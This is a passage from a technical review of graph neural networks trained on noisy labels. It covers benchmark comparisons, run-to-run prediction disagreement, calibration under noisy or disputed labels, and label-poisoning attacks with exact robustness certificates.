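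On Cora and PubMed, no general method gained more than 1.5 points over the plain GCN, and the standard deviations across runs were around 4 to 7 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that most of these methods don't make GNNs significantly more robust, but note slight gains for SCE and APL on most datasets.

The estimated transition matrices stayed close to diagonal, as in the conservative version of D-GNN. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of labels. Cora has 20 training labels per class, so 20% pair noise leaves about four wrong labels per class from which to learn the noise pattern, and a GCN can memorize those four.

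Some of the large failures have little to do with label noise. On Flickr with the published labels, forward correction scored 28.8% and SCE 31.5%, compared with 58.0% for the plain GCN. Co-teaching was 5.5 points behind on Cora before anyone added errors, which fits the idea that it discards too many good labels.

### Graph-specific methods in NoisyGL

Wang and colleagues also tested ten graph-specific methods. On nearly every graph, at least one beat the plain GCN under both kinds of noise, but none did well on all eight graphs. NRGNN was clearly better only on Cora, CiteSeer and DBLP. On Flickr, a social network with a homophily of 0.24, no method beat the plain GCN.

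Under 30% uniform noise on Cora, NRGNN with its extra edges correctly classified 78.8% of the unlabelled papers next to a mislabelled one, compared with 51.6% for the GCN. On the much denser Amazon-Photo graph, NRGNN did worse than the GCN on every group of unlabelled nodes, including those next to a mislabelled product (82.5% against 87.0%). Adding edges to a dense graph probably gives nodes more neighbours from other classes without supplying much new evidence.

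These methods also take longer to train. The slowest, RNCGLN, learns new edges and new labels during training and took 2,945.8 times as long as the GCN on DBLP, a graph of 17,716 nodes. The ratio is so large partly because the GCN trains very quickly. The recorded times, presumably in seconds, are 0.13 for the GCN and 383 for RNCGLN, which would be about six minutes. NRGNN took about 40, or 300 times as long as the GCN. Either time may be acceptable for a graph of this size if the result is better.

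On DBLP, RNCGLN mostly did worse than the GCN. It predicted the true class for only 0.35% of the mislabelled training nodes, compared with 21% for the GCN, so it had memorized nearly all the errors. On unlabelled nodes without a labelled neighbour, it scored 67.9% and the GCN 74.1%.

### The averages in BeGIN

Kim and colleagues compared 23 models on ten graphs, using labels that contained a language model's errors. They tuned each model's settings on each graph in the same way. The table shows accuracy averaged over all ten graphs.

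| Group | Models with an average | Lowest | Mean of the group | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain models | 6 | 47.0% (GAT) | 53.4% | 59.7% (GraphSAGE) |
| General noise methods | 7 | 38.8% (backward correction) | 47.0% | 52.6% (S-model) |
| Graph-specific noise methods | 7 | 39.7% (CR-GNN) | 48.0% | 55.6% (NRGNN) |

Three more graph-specific methods have no average because they ran out of memory on the four largest graphs. The noise methods use a GCN as their base, so the fairest comparison is with the plain GCN's 51.6%. Only four of the 14 beat it, and only NRGNN did so by more than one point.

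NRGNN's lead comes entirely from the four small heterophilic graphs, where it averaged 51.0% and the GCN 38.2%. On the six homophilic graphs, it scored 58.7% and the GCN 60.5%. That is surprising, because NoisyGL found NRGNN most useful on homophilic citation graphs. The kind of noise may explain the difference. When a language model mislabels a group of similar papers in the same way, linking an unlabelled paper to more of them adds more evidence for the wrong label.

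The results also depend heavily on the dataset. On Cora-ML, 12 of the 17 noise-resistant methods beat the plain GCN, by up to 4 points, but none did on the History graph of books. A researcher who tested only on Cora-ML would conclude that most of these methods work.

### What newer methods report

Neither benchmark includes DeGLIF or ICGNN, so the evidence for them comes from their own papers. Kumar and Hemachandra report that DeGLIF is up to 17.9% more accurate than other methods in relative terms. The largest absolute gain is about 8 points. The 17.9% matches the result on CiteSeer under 50% pair noise, where DeGLIF(sum) scored 54.0% and RTGNN 45.8%.

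At this noise rate, methods that use only the noisy labels reach about half of their usual accuracy. DeGLIF's gain is largest here because its 50 trusted labels indicate which of two paired classes is right.

The table shows their results on Cora with uniform noise. "Best rival" is the highest score among ten other noise methods.

| Noise rate | Plain GCN | DeGLIF(sum) | Best rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
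| 5% | 85.5 ± 0.6 | 86.1 ± 0.5 | 84.5 (CR-GNN) |
| 10% | 84.5 ± 0.5 | 84.7 ± 0.8 | 84.6 (CR-GNN) |
| 30% | 76.5 ± 1.5 | 84.3 ± 0.7 | 83.2 (CGNN) |
| 50% | 59.1 ± 2.8 | 80.5 ± 1.8 | 77.6 (RTGNN) |

At 5% noise, the plain GCN beat all ten rivals, and at 10% it beat nine. DeGLIF's lead was well under one point at both rates. Its lead was larger on CiteSeer, where it scored 81.2% against 73.9% at 10% noise. Still, someone whose labels are about as good as those of published benchmarks could easily lose accuracy by using a noise-resistant training method.

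Ju and colleagues tested ICGNN on six graphs with 20% uniform or pair noise, with five runs each. It had the highest accuracy in all 12 cases, 2.6 to 10.6 points above the plain GCN and 0.2 to 2.0 points above the next-best method. On ogbn-arxiv, they report 28.3% accuracy for ICGNN and 21.8% for CGNN, but without a plain GCN for comparison, these results don't show whether either method helped.

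### Noise and datasets that suit the method

Most papers test uniform and pair noise, often at rates of 20% or more. These conditions leave the most room for a noise-resistant method to improve results. Uniform errors are also easier for graph-specific methods to detect than errors that depend on the text or affect whole clusters, which few of the papers test.

The choice of datasets has a similar effect. Kumar and Hemachandra moved PubMed to the supplementary material because noise barely lowered accuracy there, leaving "limited scope for improvement". This is reasonable for comparing noise methods, but it means the main results include only graphs on which noise clearly lowers a plain GCN's accuracy.

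Some of the reported gains are also unrelated to label noise. When Ju and colleagues switched off ICGNN's label cleaning, its accuracy on Cora under uniform noise fell from 80.9% to 78.7%, but the plain GCN reached only 70.3%, so more than three quarters of the lead remained. That remaining lead probably came from the provisional labels for unlabelled nodes and from training the model to predict edges, both of which might also help when labels are correct. In NoisyGL, with no noise added to the published labels, SCE beat the GCN by 1.4 points on Cora and JoCoR beat it by 2.5 points on CiteSeer. A paper can separate such gains from noise resistance by reporting how much each method gains at 0% added noise.

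### Tuning on clean or noisy validation labels

Every method has settings, such as a threshold for flagging labels, and researchers normally pick the values that give the highest validation accuracy. Validation labels in a real dataset have errors too, so Wang and colleagues corrupted them along with the training labels.

Noisy validation labels make small differences hard to see. Suppose two settings would give true accuracies of 78% and 76% on Cora, which has seven classes. With 30% uniform noise and errors independent of the labels, the expected validation scores are 55.7% and 54.4%. The gap of 1.3 points is six or seven of the 500 validation papers, and the standard error of each score is about 2.2 points. The comparison is more reliable if the two settings make mostly the same predictions, but the better one will still often score lower. Pair noise is worse, because a setting gets a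 higher score when it reproduces the raters' errors.

Clean validation labels matter most for methods with many settings. In NoisyGL's search, CR-GNN has two extra weights with ten possible values each, which gives 100 combinations even with the learning rate fixed. Clean labels can guide that search, but with noisy ones a combination may score best by luck. A plain GCN has fewer settings to tune, so noisy validation labels can do it less harm.

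Several papers rely on correct labels for tuning. *Learning Graph Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* recommends treating the transition matrix as a setting to tune on "some clean validation data". Kumar and Hemachandra describe adding noise only to the training data, so they apparently tuned DeGLIF's thresholds on 500 validation labels without added errors, and also used 50 of those nodes as the trusted set.

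Someone with 500 correct validation labels could also train on them. Kipf and Welling's GCN reached 81.5% accuracy on Cora with 140 labels, while DeGLIF reached 80.5% with 1,208 training labels, half of them wrong. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different splits. But a GCN trained only on the validation labels would be a sensible baseline for any method that tunes on clean labels, especially at high noise rates.

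### Rivals that score differently in different papers

Researchers who propose a method also have to test the competing methods themselves, and the results can vary enormously between papers. The table compares accuracy on Amazon-Photo with 20% uniform noise in two papers. Kumar and Hemachandra labelled 5% of the nodes for training and Ju and colleagues only 1%, so the scores in the second column should be lower.

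| Method | In the DeGLIF paper | In the ICGNN paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain GCN | 85.7 ± 1.0 | 82.2 ± 0.9 |
| RTGNN | 84.0 ± 2.2 | 84.8 ± 3.3 |
| CGNN | 69.6 ± 22.8 | 85.3 ± 0.9 |
| NRGNN | 66.5 ± 5.1 | 83.7 ± 3.9 |
| CR-GNN | 19.2 ± 34.3 | 81.5 ± 4.6 |

The plain GCN behaves as expected, but CR-GNN scored 62 points higher with a fifth of the labels. A standard deviation of 34 points suggests that most of its runs in the DeGLIF paper failed to train. NRGNN is far worse than a plain GCN in one paper and slightly better in the other. Differences in the code, the settings or the split could explain this without anyone having deliberately favoured their own method. Researchers usually know how to make their own method work and have less time to spend on other methods.

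The DeGLIF paper also reports higher accuracy for RTGNN on Cora with 45% uniform noise (84.0%) than with 5% (79.2%). More wrong labels shouldn't improve a model, so the settings probably suited some noise rates better than others.

### Gains smaller than the spread between runs

In seven of ICGNN's 12 comparisons, its lead was no larger than the runner-up's standard deviation. On PubMed with uniform noise, for example, ICGNN scored 80.3 ± 0.5 and CR-GNN scored 80.1 ± 0.9. With five runs each, the standard error of that difference is about 0.5 points, more than twice the difference itself. Ju and colleagues report that most of their leads over the runner-up are statistically significant, but at the 0.1 level, which is more lenient than the usual 0.05. ICGNN did win all 12 comparisons, which is some evidence that it is slightly better than its rivals, at least as Ju and colleagues ran them.

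In the NoisyGL benchmark, APL beat the GCN on Cora by 1.3 points under 30% uniform label noise. With ten runs, the standard error of that difference is about 1.9 points if the runs are independent. Benchmarks can therefore miss small real gains, and individual papers can report gains that aren't there.

Much of this spread comes from which labels happen to be wrong in each run. Researchers could remove this source of variation by training both methods on the same ten sets of corrupted labels and reporting the difference on each set. If one method is about a point more accurate on nine of the ten, the gain is probably real, even though the accuracies vary by four points.

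## Experiments that retrain the same model

To see how steady a GNN's predictions are for one set of labels, researchers retrain it with the same labels, split and settings and check which predictions change. Most noise experiments can't show this because each run draws new wrong labels.

### How far two runs can disagree

Prediction disagreement, the share of nodes that two runs classify differently, depends only on the predictions, so errors in the test labels don't affect it. The accuracy of the runs still limits it. Klabunde and Lemmerich (2022), in *On the Prediction Instability of Graph Neural Networks*, give the limits for two runs with error rates $E_1$ and $E_2$:

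$$|E_1 - E_2| \;\le\; d \;\le\; \min(1,\; E_1 + E_2)$$

If one run misclassifies 15% of the nodes and another misclassifies 19%, their predictions differ on at least 4% of the nodes, because the less accurate run must be wrong on at least that many nodes that the other gets right. They differ on at most 34%, because two runs can differ on a node only if at least one of them is wrong there.

Two runs with 81% accuracy each can disagree on 0 to 38% of the nodes. If each run made its mistakes on random nodes, independently of the other, they would disagree on at least 31%.

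*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), a study of image networks, concludes that disagreement between training runs cannot be inferred from accuracy. It gives the example of a training procedure without randomness, which always has zero disagreement, however inaccurate the model is.

### Fifty runs on each graph

Klabunde and Lemmerich trained a GCN and a GAT 50 times on each of seven graphs. They used 20 training labels per class and changed only the random starting weights, although some GPU calculations also vary slightly from run to run. The table shows the GCN's results on five of the graphs. The last column gives the share of one run's misclassified nodes that another run classified differently.

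| Graph | Accuracy | Disagreement | Disagreement on nodes one run got wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CiteSeer | 69.11 ± 0.61% | 7.3% | 15.7% |
| PubMed | 76.78 ± 0.55% | 2.6% | 5.8% |
| WikiCS (Wikipedia articles) | 79.42 ± 0.20% | 3.3% | 9.9% |
| Amazon Computers | 80.96 ± 1.21% | 10.5% | 33.3% |
| Coauthor Physics | 92.67 ± 0.34% | 1.6% | 12.3% |

On Amazon Computers, accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.21 points across runs, so the accuracies of two runs typically differ by about 1.4 points. Yet the runs classified 10.5% of the test products differently, or nearly 1,400 out of about 13,000. On roughly 8% of the products, one run was right and the other wrong, and these gains and losses mostly cancel in the accuracy. On another 2%, both were wrong but assigned different categories.

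Still, 10.5% is far below the 31% that independent mistakes would produce, so the runs share most of their errors. The overlap was greatest on PubMed, where if one run got a paper wrong, another run gave the same wrong answer 94% of the time. Some of these shared errors may come from the labels rather than the model. If the alphabetical rule labels a paper type 1 and every run predicts type 2, the runs will agree with one another but all be marked wrong. Low disagreement is therefore weak evidence that the predictions are correct.

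### Which nodes change class

Klabunde and Lemmerich divided the nodes into seven equal groups by PageRank, a measure of how central a node is in the graph. On every graph except PubMed, disagreement was lower on central nodes than on peripheral ones. Most of this difference seems to come from accuracy, because the model is also right more often on central nodes. Among nodes that one run got wrong, disagreement was often about the same at every level of centrality. Differences in disagreement between classes also mostly followed accuracy, and small classes were no less stable than large ones.

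Klabunde and Lemmerich varied the labelled share from 1% to 60% of the nodes, with ten splits per graph, which took 42,000 training runs. The error rate and the disagreement also fell as the number of labels grew, except on PubMed, where disagreement did not fall. They found no single property of PubMed that would explain this.

The model's settings had effects of their own:

- Wider layers lowered disagreement, even where they didn't improve accuracy.
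- Extra layers raised it. On Coauthor Physics, disagreement rose almost fourfold between the shallowest and the deepest models, although accuracy fell little.
- High dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, raised the GCN's disagreement on six of the seven graphs.
- Strong penalties on large weights lowered disagreement on five of the seven.

Combining the most stable settings gave lower disagreement than the standard settings on six of the seven graphs for a GCN and on five for a GAT. Klabunde and Lemmerich chose these settings from experiments on the same graphs, so the reduction could be smaller on a new graph.

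They conclude that improving accuracy almost always improves stability as well. This is partly arithmetic, since a lower error rate also lowers the maximum possible disagreement. The rule is reasonable for choosing between versions of a model on one graph, but it fails between graphs. The GCN was about four points more accurate on Amazon Computers than on PubMed, yet its retrained copies disagreed four times as often, so anyone who needs stable predictions has to measure the disagreement directly.

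### Later work on repeated runs

Later studies of GNNs have mostly looked at other signs of instability. Morris, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Geometric Instability of Graph Neural Networks on Large Graphs*, trained four kinds of GNN with 30 random seeds and compared the node representations. For each run, they averaged the similarity between linked nodes, then measured instability as the standard deviation of that average across runs. GIN was the least stable and GAT the most stable on both Cora and ogbn-arxiv. They also found some evidence that models with steadier representations have steadier accuracy. But this measure reduces each run to a single number, so two runs could have the same average even if their representations of individual nodes differed greatly.

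In *Graph Relearn Network*, Huang, Li and colleagues suggest a cause of the instability. A GCN's accuracy on Cora varied from 85.84% to 88.66% between runs, and within a single run some nodes kept changing class as training went on. One Cora paper's predicted class changed around the 170th pass through the data and had changed again, to a third class, by the 223rd. Between 5% and 15% of the nodes behaved like this, mostly at the edges of clusters and where clusters meet, which fits the finding that peripheral nodes are less stable. If a node is still switching when training stops, its final class depends on the stopping point, but a node that switches within one run need not end up in different classes across runs.

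Random starting weights are only one source of variation. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks on tabular and image data, but not graphs, and varied either the starting weights, the order of the training data or the dropout. The starting weights often caused the most disagreement between networks of nearly equal accuracy. If the same holds for GNNs, Klabunde and Lemmerich varied the source that often matters most.

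Repeating a seed doesn't guarantee the same result either. Klabunde and Lemmerich's GCN was fully reproducible with a fixed seed, but their GAT sometimes wasn't. *What Does Graph Self-Supervision Add to Node Classification?* reran its experiments on another machine with the same numerical seeds. The accuracy of individual GCN runs changed by 0.59 to 0.89 points on average, about half the expected difference between two unrelated seeds. The software versions may also have differed, so the hardware may not be the cause. Averages over ten seeds changed by up to 0.94 points, which is as large as many published gains.

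### Changing the data split

A new split changes which nodes are used for training and testing, and usually changes the score more than a new seed does. On PubMed, the standard deviation of the GCN's score was 0.55 points in Klabunde and Lemmerich's runs on one split. Shchur and colleagues measured 2.9 points, about five times as much, over 100 random splits with the same number of training labels.

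The gap can be much smaller when there are more labels. *Learning Pseudo-Riemannian Manifolds for Heterophilic Graphs via Graph Signature* (2026) tested its model on five large heterophilic graphs, using ten splits and three seeds. The standard deviation across seeds on a fixed split ranged from 0.25 to 0.50 points. Across splits it ranged from 0.56 to 1.00, and the paper concludes that the split is the dominant source of variation. But each score across splits comes from a single run, so that spread probably includes training randomness. For a graph based on the game Minesweeper, the standard deviation is 0.50 across seeds and 0.68 across splits. If the two sources are independent, the split alone accounts for √(0.68² − 0.50²), or about 0.46 points, slightly less than the seed.

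In *Not All Nodes Are Created Equal*, Jami, Altstidl and colleagues (2026) investigated why some splits are easier than others. They suspected that random test sets differ in how many nodes have neighbours of their own class. Their method sorts the nodes into ten bins by the share of neighbours in the same class, divides each bin by class and assigns the nodes to four groups in turn. Each group serves once as the test set. Across 15 datasets and seven architectures, the method had the best average rank for low spread between test sets on 13 of the datasets. Balancing the classes alone helped very little.

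When the test set's average homophily had a significant effect, it explained between 2% and 29% of the variation in accuracy between random splits, so much of that variation must have other causes. The method also relies on recorded labels, so a mislabelled paper surrounded by papers of its true class appears to have no similar neighbours and goes in the wrong bin.

More worryingly, the most accurate architecture on eight of the 15 datasets depended on how the researchers made the split. Some of these were presumably near-ties, but which GNN is reported as the best on a dataset may still depend as much on the split as on the GNN.

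Both studies of random splits compare accuracies, not individual predictions, so they don't show how many nodes would get a different predicted class if researchers had labelled a different set of training nodes. That number could easily be larger than the number that change with a new seed.

### What a GNN's confidence means

For each node, a GNN assigns a probability to every class, and the highest of these is its confidence. Low confidence might identify the nodes that are likely to change class in another run, but that depends first on whether the confidence is accurate.

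A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of nodes in bin *m* and *n* is the total number of nodes. If one bin has 600 nodes with an average confidence of 65% and an accuracy of 85%, and the other has 400 nodes with an average confidence of 90% and an accuracy of 95%, the ECE is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 5 = 14 points.

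Image networks are often overconfident, but Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *WATS* that GNNs tend to be underconfident, especially on nodes with few links. The common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw class scores by a number *T* before turning them into probabilities. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the top class gets 67% at *T* = 1 and 87% at *T* = 0.5, which doubles the scores. Researchers choose a single *T* using the validation labels, whereas WATS gives each node its own temperature based on the structure of the graph around it. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) of a graph convolutional network (GCN) in percentage points, averaged over ten runs.

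| Graph | No correction | One temperature | WATS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CiteSeer | 23.20 | 2.57 | 2.15 |
| Cora | 22.44 | 2.25 | 2.13 |
| PubMed | 14.33 | 2.55 | 1.04 |
| Amazon Computers | 5.94 | 3.88 | 1.31 |
| Reddit | 6.69 | 1.64 | 1.02 |

On Cora, a single temperature removes most of the error, and the further gain from WATS is within the spread between runs. On PubMed and Amazon Computers, separate temperatures help more.

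### Whether confidence reveals the shaky cases

Calibration describes groups of nodes. Suppose two runs each classify the same 100 papers with 70% confidence, and each gets 70 right. Both are perfectly calibrated on these papers, but they could disagree on as many as 60 of them. Temperature scaling can't reduce this disagreement, because dividing all of a node's scores by the same positive number never changes which class scores highest. The GCN was quite well calibrated on Amazon Computers before any correction, although its runs disagreed most there. This comparison is rough, because the calibration study used more training labels.

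Low confidence is probably still a useful warning that a prediction may change if the model is retrained. Klabunde and Lemmerich found that the probability of each class changed by 2.4 points on average between runs on Amazon Computers. With ten classes, that adds up to 24 points per node, so about 12 points of probability moved between classes. On PubMed, which has three classes, under 4 points moved. A shift of 12 points can easily swap the top two classes of a node if their probabilities are 50% and 40%, but not if they are 95% and 3%. The predicted class should therefore change mostly at nodes where the top two probabilities are close.

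But an uncorrected GNN has low confidence on many nodes that it classifies correctly. A reviewer who checked every prediction below 60% would probably see a lot of sparsely linked papers that the model had classified correctly. Training the model ten times and listing the nodes whose predicted class changes is a more direct test of stability, and it takes seconds for a small GCN.

### Calibration against wrong labels

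ECE compares confidence with recorded labels, so label errors distort it as they distort accuracy. If 7% of the labels in a three-class graph are wrong at random, a GNN that is right on 90% of the papers in a bin matches only about 84% of their labels. If its confidence there is 90%, it is calibrated but looks six points overconfident. It would look perfectly calibrated at 84% confidence, when it is actually underconfident. Choosing a temperature on such labels would therefore push a calibrated model towards underconfidence, even with more labels of the same kind.

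A GNN that has learned the raters' mistakes also matches their incorrect labels, so it can be overconfident about the true classes and still have a low expected calibration error (ECE) when measured against the raters' labels.

In October 2026, Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, proposed a correction for tasks with two classes. Suppose a rater wrongly marks 10% of the honest accounts as fraudulent and correctly marks 80% of the fraudulent ones. If *A* is 1 for a "fraudulent" label and 0 otherwise, the corrected label is

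$$U = \frac{A - 0.1}{0.8 - 0.1}$$

A "fraudulent" label becomes 1.29 and an "honest" one −0.14. Although these values fall outside the range 0 to 1, their average over many accounts estimates the true share of fraud. If the rater marks 45% of the accounts in a bin as fraudulent, the corrected average is 0.35 / 0.7 = 50%. A model that gives these accounts a 50% chance of fraud is calibrated, although the raw labels would make it look off by five percentage points.

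The raters' error rates are normally unknown. With three or more raters per item, Hanada and Futami estimate them with the Dawid–Skene model. With two raters, Hanada and Futami compare the ratings of items that the classifier scores high with those of items it scores low.

One experiment used data about people's incomes, with simulated raters and the original labels as the truth. Before recalibration, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 6.6 points on average. Replacing each prediction with the average noisy label in its bin raised it to 9.2, while the same procedure with corrected labels lowered it to 0.8. On a medical dataset, however, temperature scaling with corrected labels raised the ECE from 10.7 to 12.1.

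They also used real ratings from three people per photograph to separate animals from vehicles. Fitting the model to the raters' average answers improved its calibration against those answers but worsened it against the reference labels, while the corrected version had the opposite effect.

The method assumes that a rater's error rate depends only on the true class, not on the model's score. This is doubtful in a citation graph, where papers that discuss two types of diabetes would tend to get middling scores and more wrong labels. The method also needs several raters per node and handles only two classes, so it could not work on any standard citation benchmark without changes.

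### Calibration against disputed labels

When raters legitimately disagree, a majority vote hides the disagreement. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (March 2026) argue that models should be calibrated to the whole distribution of raters' answers. If 70% of raters would choose type 2, the model's confidence in type 2 should be 70%.

Temperature scaling on majority votes can move a model's confidence away from the raters' distribution. If 70% of raters label each paper in a group of similar papers type 2 and 30% label it type 1, the majority label is type 2 for every paper, so the loss keeps falling as the model's confidence in type 2 approaches 100%. In a small simulation with such a group, temperature scaling raised the ECE against the raters' distribution from 6.26 to 9.64 points, but a researcher who had only the majority votes would have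 reported an improvement, because the ECE against those votes fell from 3.25 to 1.11.

Tao and colleagues then used a set of 10,000 small photographs with about 51 ratings each. After temperature scaling on majority votes, one network's ECE against the raters' distribution was 4.29 points. Fitting the temperature to all the ratings gave 1.51, and fitting it to one randomly chosen rating per photograph gave 1.45. One rating per photograph is enough because the method estimates only one number from thousands of photographs, and random ratings include disagreement in the right proportion.

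For graph benchmarks with one human label per node, ordinary temperature scaling already has the right target if each label is roughly what a randomly chosen competent person would say. The labels in ogbn-arxiv might come close to meeting this condition, but PubMed's don't, because its alphabetical rule always settles a given dispute the same way.

Tao and colleagues also propose a version that needs only majority votes and estimates the raters' disagreement from the model's average uncertainty. It worked well on their images and texts, where the networks were overconfident, but it looks like a poor choice for an underconfident GNN. If a GNN on Cora gives the recorded class a probability of 60% on average, the method would set a target of about 66% for every paper, even if all raters agreed.

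The March and October corrections also have different goals and can give very different answers for the same ratings. Suppose 70% of the ratings in a group of items are "positive". Tao and colleagues would want a confidence of 70%. Under Hanada and Futami's model, if every rater is right 70% of the time on both classes, all the items are truly positive and the right confidence is 100%. Either correction makes sense only after someone decides whether the raters are making mistakes or holding different opinions.

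### Disagreement when training labels are wrong

No study seems to have measured how much runs of the same GNN disagree when some training labels are wrong, although one may exist. Accuracy varies much more between runs when label noise is injected, but each run in those experiments had different wrong labels.

The closest evidence comes from other kinds of neural network. *The Dynamic of Consensus in Deep Networks* (2022) trained groups of networks on the same data. The networks learned the same examples at about the same time when the labels were clean, but different examples at different times when the labels were noisy. The paper uses this difference to find wrong labels. These results cover only training examples, so they don't show that predictions on new items also become less stable.

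Apicella and colleagues cite earlier work which found that noisier data tend to increase the number of models with nearly equal accuracy. In their own experiments, however, larger groups of such models didn't necessarily disagree more on individual items.

Label errors could make the predictions of retrained GNNs either less or more stable. Random errors lower accuracy, and Klabunde and Lemmerich found that less accurate models usually disagree more. Errors that the raters share could instead make predictions look stable, because every run would probably learn the same wrong class.

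In a simple experiment, researchers could corrupt the training labels once, train a GCN 50 times on that set, and compare the disagreement among these models with that among 50 trained on the published labels. They would then repeat this for other sets of wrong labels, including sets with shared errors. This would take very little compute compared with the 42,000 models that Klabunde and Lemmerich trained to study the number of labels.

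## Worst-case attacks and guarantees

Ten training runs with random label errors show how a typical set of errors affects a GNN, but they show little about the most harmful set of the same size. If seven of Cora's 140 training labels are wrong, there are about 50 quadrillion ways to choose the seven papers and their wrong classes, and ten runs test only ten of them.

In *Rethinking Label Poisoning for GNNs*, Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024) found the worst case for one changed label by trying every possible change on a small part of the citation graph Cora-ML, with 93 papers in three classes. The most harmful change lowered a GCN's accuracy from 81.3% to 64.4%, averaged over ten splits.

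### Flips chosen to do damage

Trying every combination of label flips is impossible on larger graphs, so researchers replace the GNN with a simpler model whose response to label changes they can calculate. They search for the flips that harm this model most, then train the real GNN on the flipped labels. They call this label poisoning because someone with access to the labels could do it deliberately. It is also useful for measuring how much damage an unlucky set of errors could do.

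Lingam and colleagues compared random and chosen flips on ogbn-arxiv.

| Training labels changed | Accuracy with random flips | Accuracy with chosen flips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 67.1% | 64.3% |
| 3% | 67.1% | 62.2% |
| 5% | 66.9% | 48.2% |

Someone who tested only random flips would conclude that 5% noise hardly matters.

The paper also criticizes how earlier studies tested label flips chosen by an attacker. Those studies typically trained on about 140 nodes but validated on 500 nodes with correct labels, gave every class the same number of labels, and kept the model's default settings, which a careful user would at least tune. They also didn't report how much results varied across data splits, and they tested only models without any defence.

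Correcting these problems changed the measured damage by about nine points on average. Random splits and tuning reduced the harm from label flips, while corrupting the validation labels increased it. After tuning, one published method did no more damage than random flips when 5% or 15% of the labels changed. An earlier workshop paper by the same researchers, *Pitfalls in Evaluating GNNs Under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2023), reported differences of up to 19 points on Cora-ML.

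Even a good search finds only a lower bound on the worst-case damage. Lingam and colleagues found that their searches usually did more harm when limited to swapping labels between two classes than when allowed to use any class. The unrestricted search includes all those swaps, so in these cases it must have missed the worst set of label changes. The researchers attribute this partly to the unrestricted search fitting too closely to the weaknesses of the simpler model.

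Tests of defences have the same limitation. Bissessur, Bal and Muehlebach (2026), in *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning*, trained a GCN while repeatedly changing the labels that fitted worst with their neighbours. When an attacker chose and flipped 10% of Cora-ML's training labels, the method reached 77.7% accuracy, compared with 64.7% for a plain GCN. RTGNN and CR-GNN, both designed for random noise, did worse than the plain GCN. These results cover only the flips tested, and a better search might find more harmful ones.

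### What a certificate proves

A robustness certificate is a proof that a prediction, or a given number of predictions, can't change if up to a certain number of training labels change. Suppose a paper gets the majority label of its five labelled neighbours, four of which are type 2 and one type 1. Changing any one label leaves a majority for type 2, so the prediction has a certificate for one change. It can't have one for two changes, because changing two of the type 2 labels to type 1 reverses the vote.

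A certificate is harder to find for a GNN because changing a label also changes the trained weights, so the proof has to cover the result of retraining on every permitted set of labels.

### An exact certificate for very wide networks

Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, solved this problem for networks with infinitely wide layers. In such a network, the neural tangent kernel, which measures the similarity between two nodes, stays fixed during training. With a suitable loss, the trained network then makes the same predictions as a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier. With two classes coded as +1 and −1, its score for node *t* is

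$$p_t = \sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i\,\alpha_i\,Q_{ti}$$

Here *m* is the number of labelled nodes, $y_i$ is the label of node *i* and $Q_{ti}$ is the kernel's value for nodes *t* and *i*. Training chooses the weights $\alpha_i$, each between 0 and a fixed limit *C*. The sign of the score gives the class. Changing a label reverses the sign of one term, and retraining can also change all the weights.

For a node with a positive score, the certificate requires the lowest score that any permitted set of flips could produce after retraining. Sabanayagam and colleagues turn this search into a problem that standard software can solve:

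1. They replace retraining with a list of equations and inequalities. Training a support vector machine is a convex problem, so the weights that satisfy this list are exactly the ones that training could produce.
2. They replace products of unknowns, such as $y_i\alpha_i$, with a new variable $z_i$ and linear constraints. These are $-\alpha_i \le z_i \le \alpha_i$ and $\alpha_i - C(1-y_i) \le z_i \le C(1+y_i) - \alpha_i$. If *C* is 1 and $\alpha_i$ is 0.3, the constraints leave only $z_i = 0.3$ for a label of +1 and only $z_i = -0.3$ for a label of −1.
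3. They represent each yes-or-no choice, such as whether to flip a label, by a variable that must be 0 or 1.

The result is a mixed-integer linear program. If the lowest score is above zero, no permitted set of flips can change the prediction. Otherwise, the solution identifies a set that does, counting a score of exactly zero as a change. No step loses precision, so the certificate is exact for the infinitely wide network. However, the program needs three binary variables per labelled node, and the solving time can grow exponentially with the number of these variables.

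Single-node certificates consider the worst set of label flips for each node separately, but a model is trained on only one set of labels. Suppose flipping label A changes only the prediction for paper 1, and flipping label B changes only the prediction for paper 2. If one flip is allowed, neither prediction can be certified, but at least one of them always stays the same. Sabanayagam and colleagues therefore also compute a collective certificate, which is based on the single set of flips that changes the most test predictions.

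### The plateau and the ranking of architectures

Most of their experiments use graphs with two classes and ten training labels per class, so flipping one label changes 5% of them. The table shows the collective result for a GCN on 50 test nodes, as the percentage of predictions that no permitted set of flips can change. Polblogs is a network of political blogs, and each of the other two graphs contains the two largest classes of a citation graph.

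| Graph | 5% flipped | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% | 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora-ML | 86.4 | 55.6 | 46.8 | 43.6 | 43.6 | 41.6 | 8.4 |
| Polblogs | 73.2 | 42.4 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 4.4 |
| Citeseer | 65.6 | 50.0 | 41.6 | 35.6 | 29.2 | 21.6 | 6.8 |

On Cora-ML and Polblogs, the share drops quickly and then stays nearly constant up to 30%. Sabanayagam and colleagues say the cause of this plateau is unclear. One possible cause is that a few well-chosen flips push almost every test node into one class. Nodes already in that class would keep their prediction, and with two classes of similar size they would be a little under half of the total. This would fit Polblogs and Cora-ML, but not the steadier decline on Citeseer.

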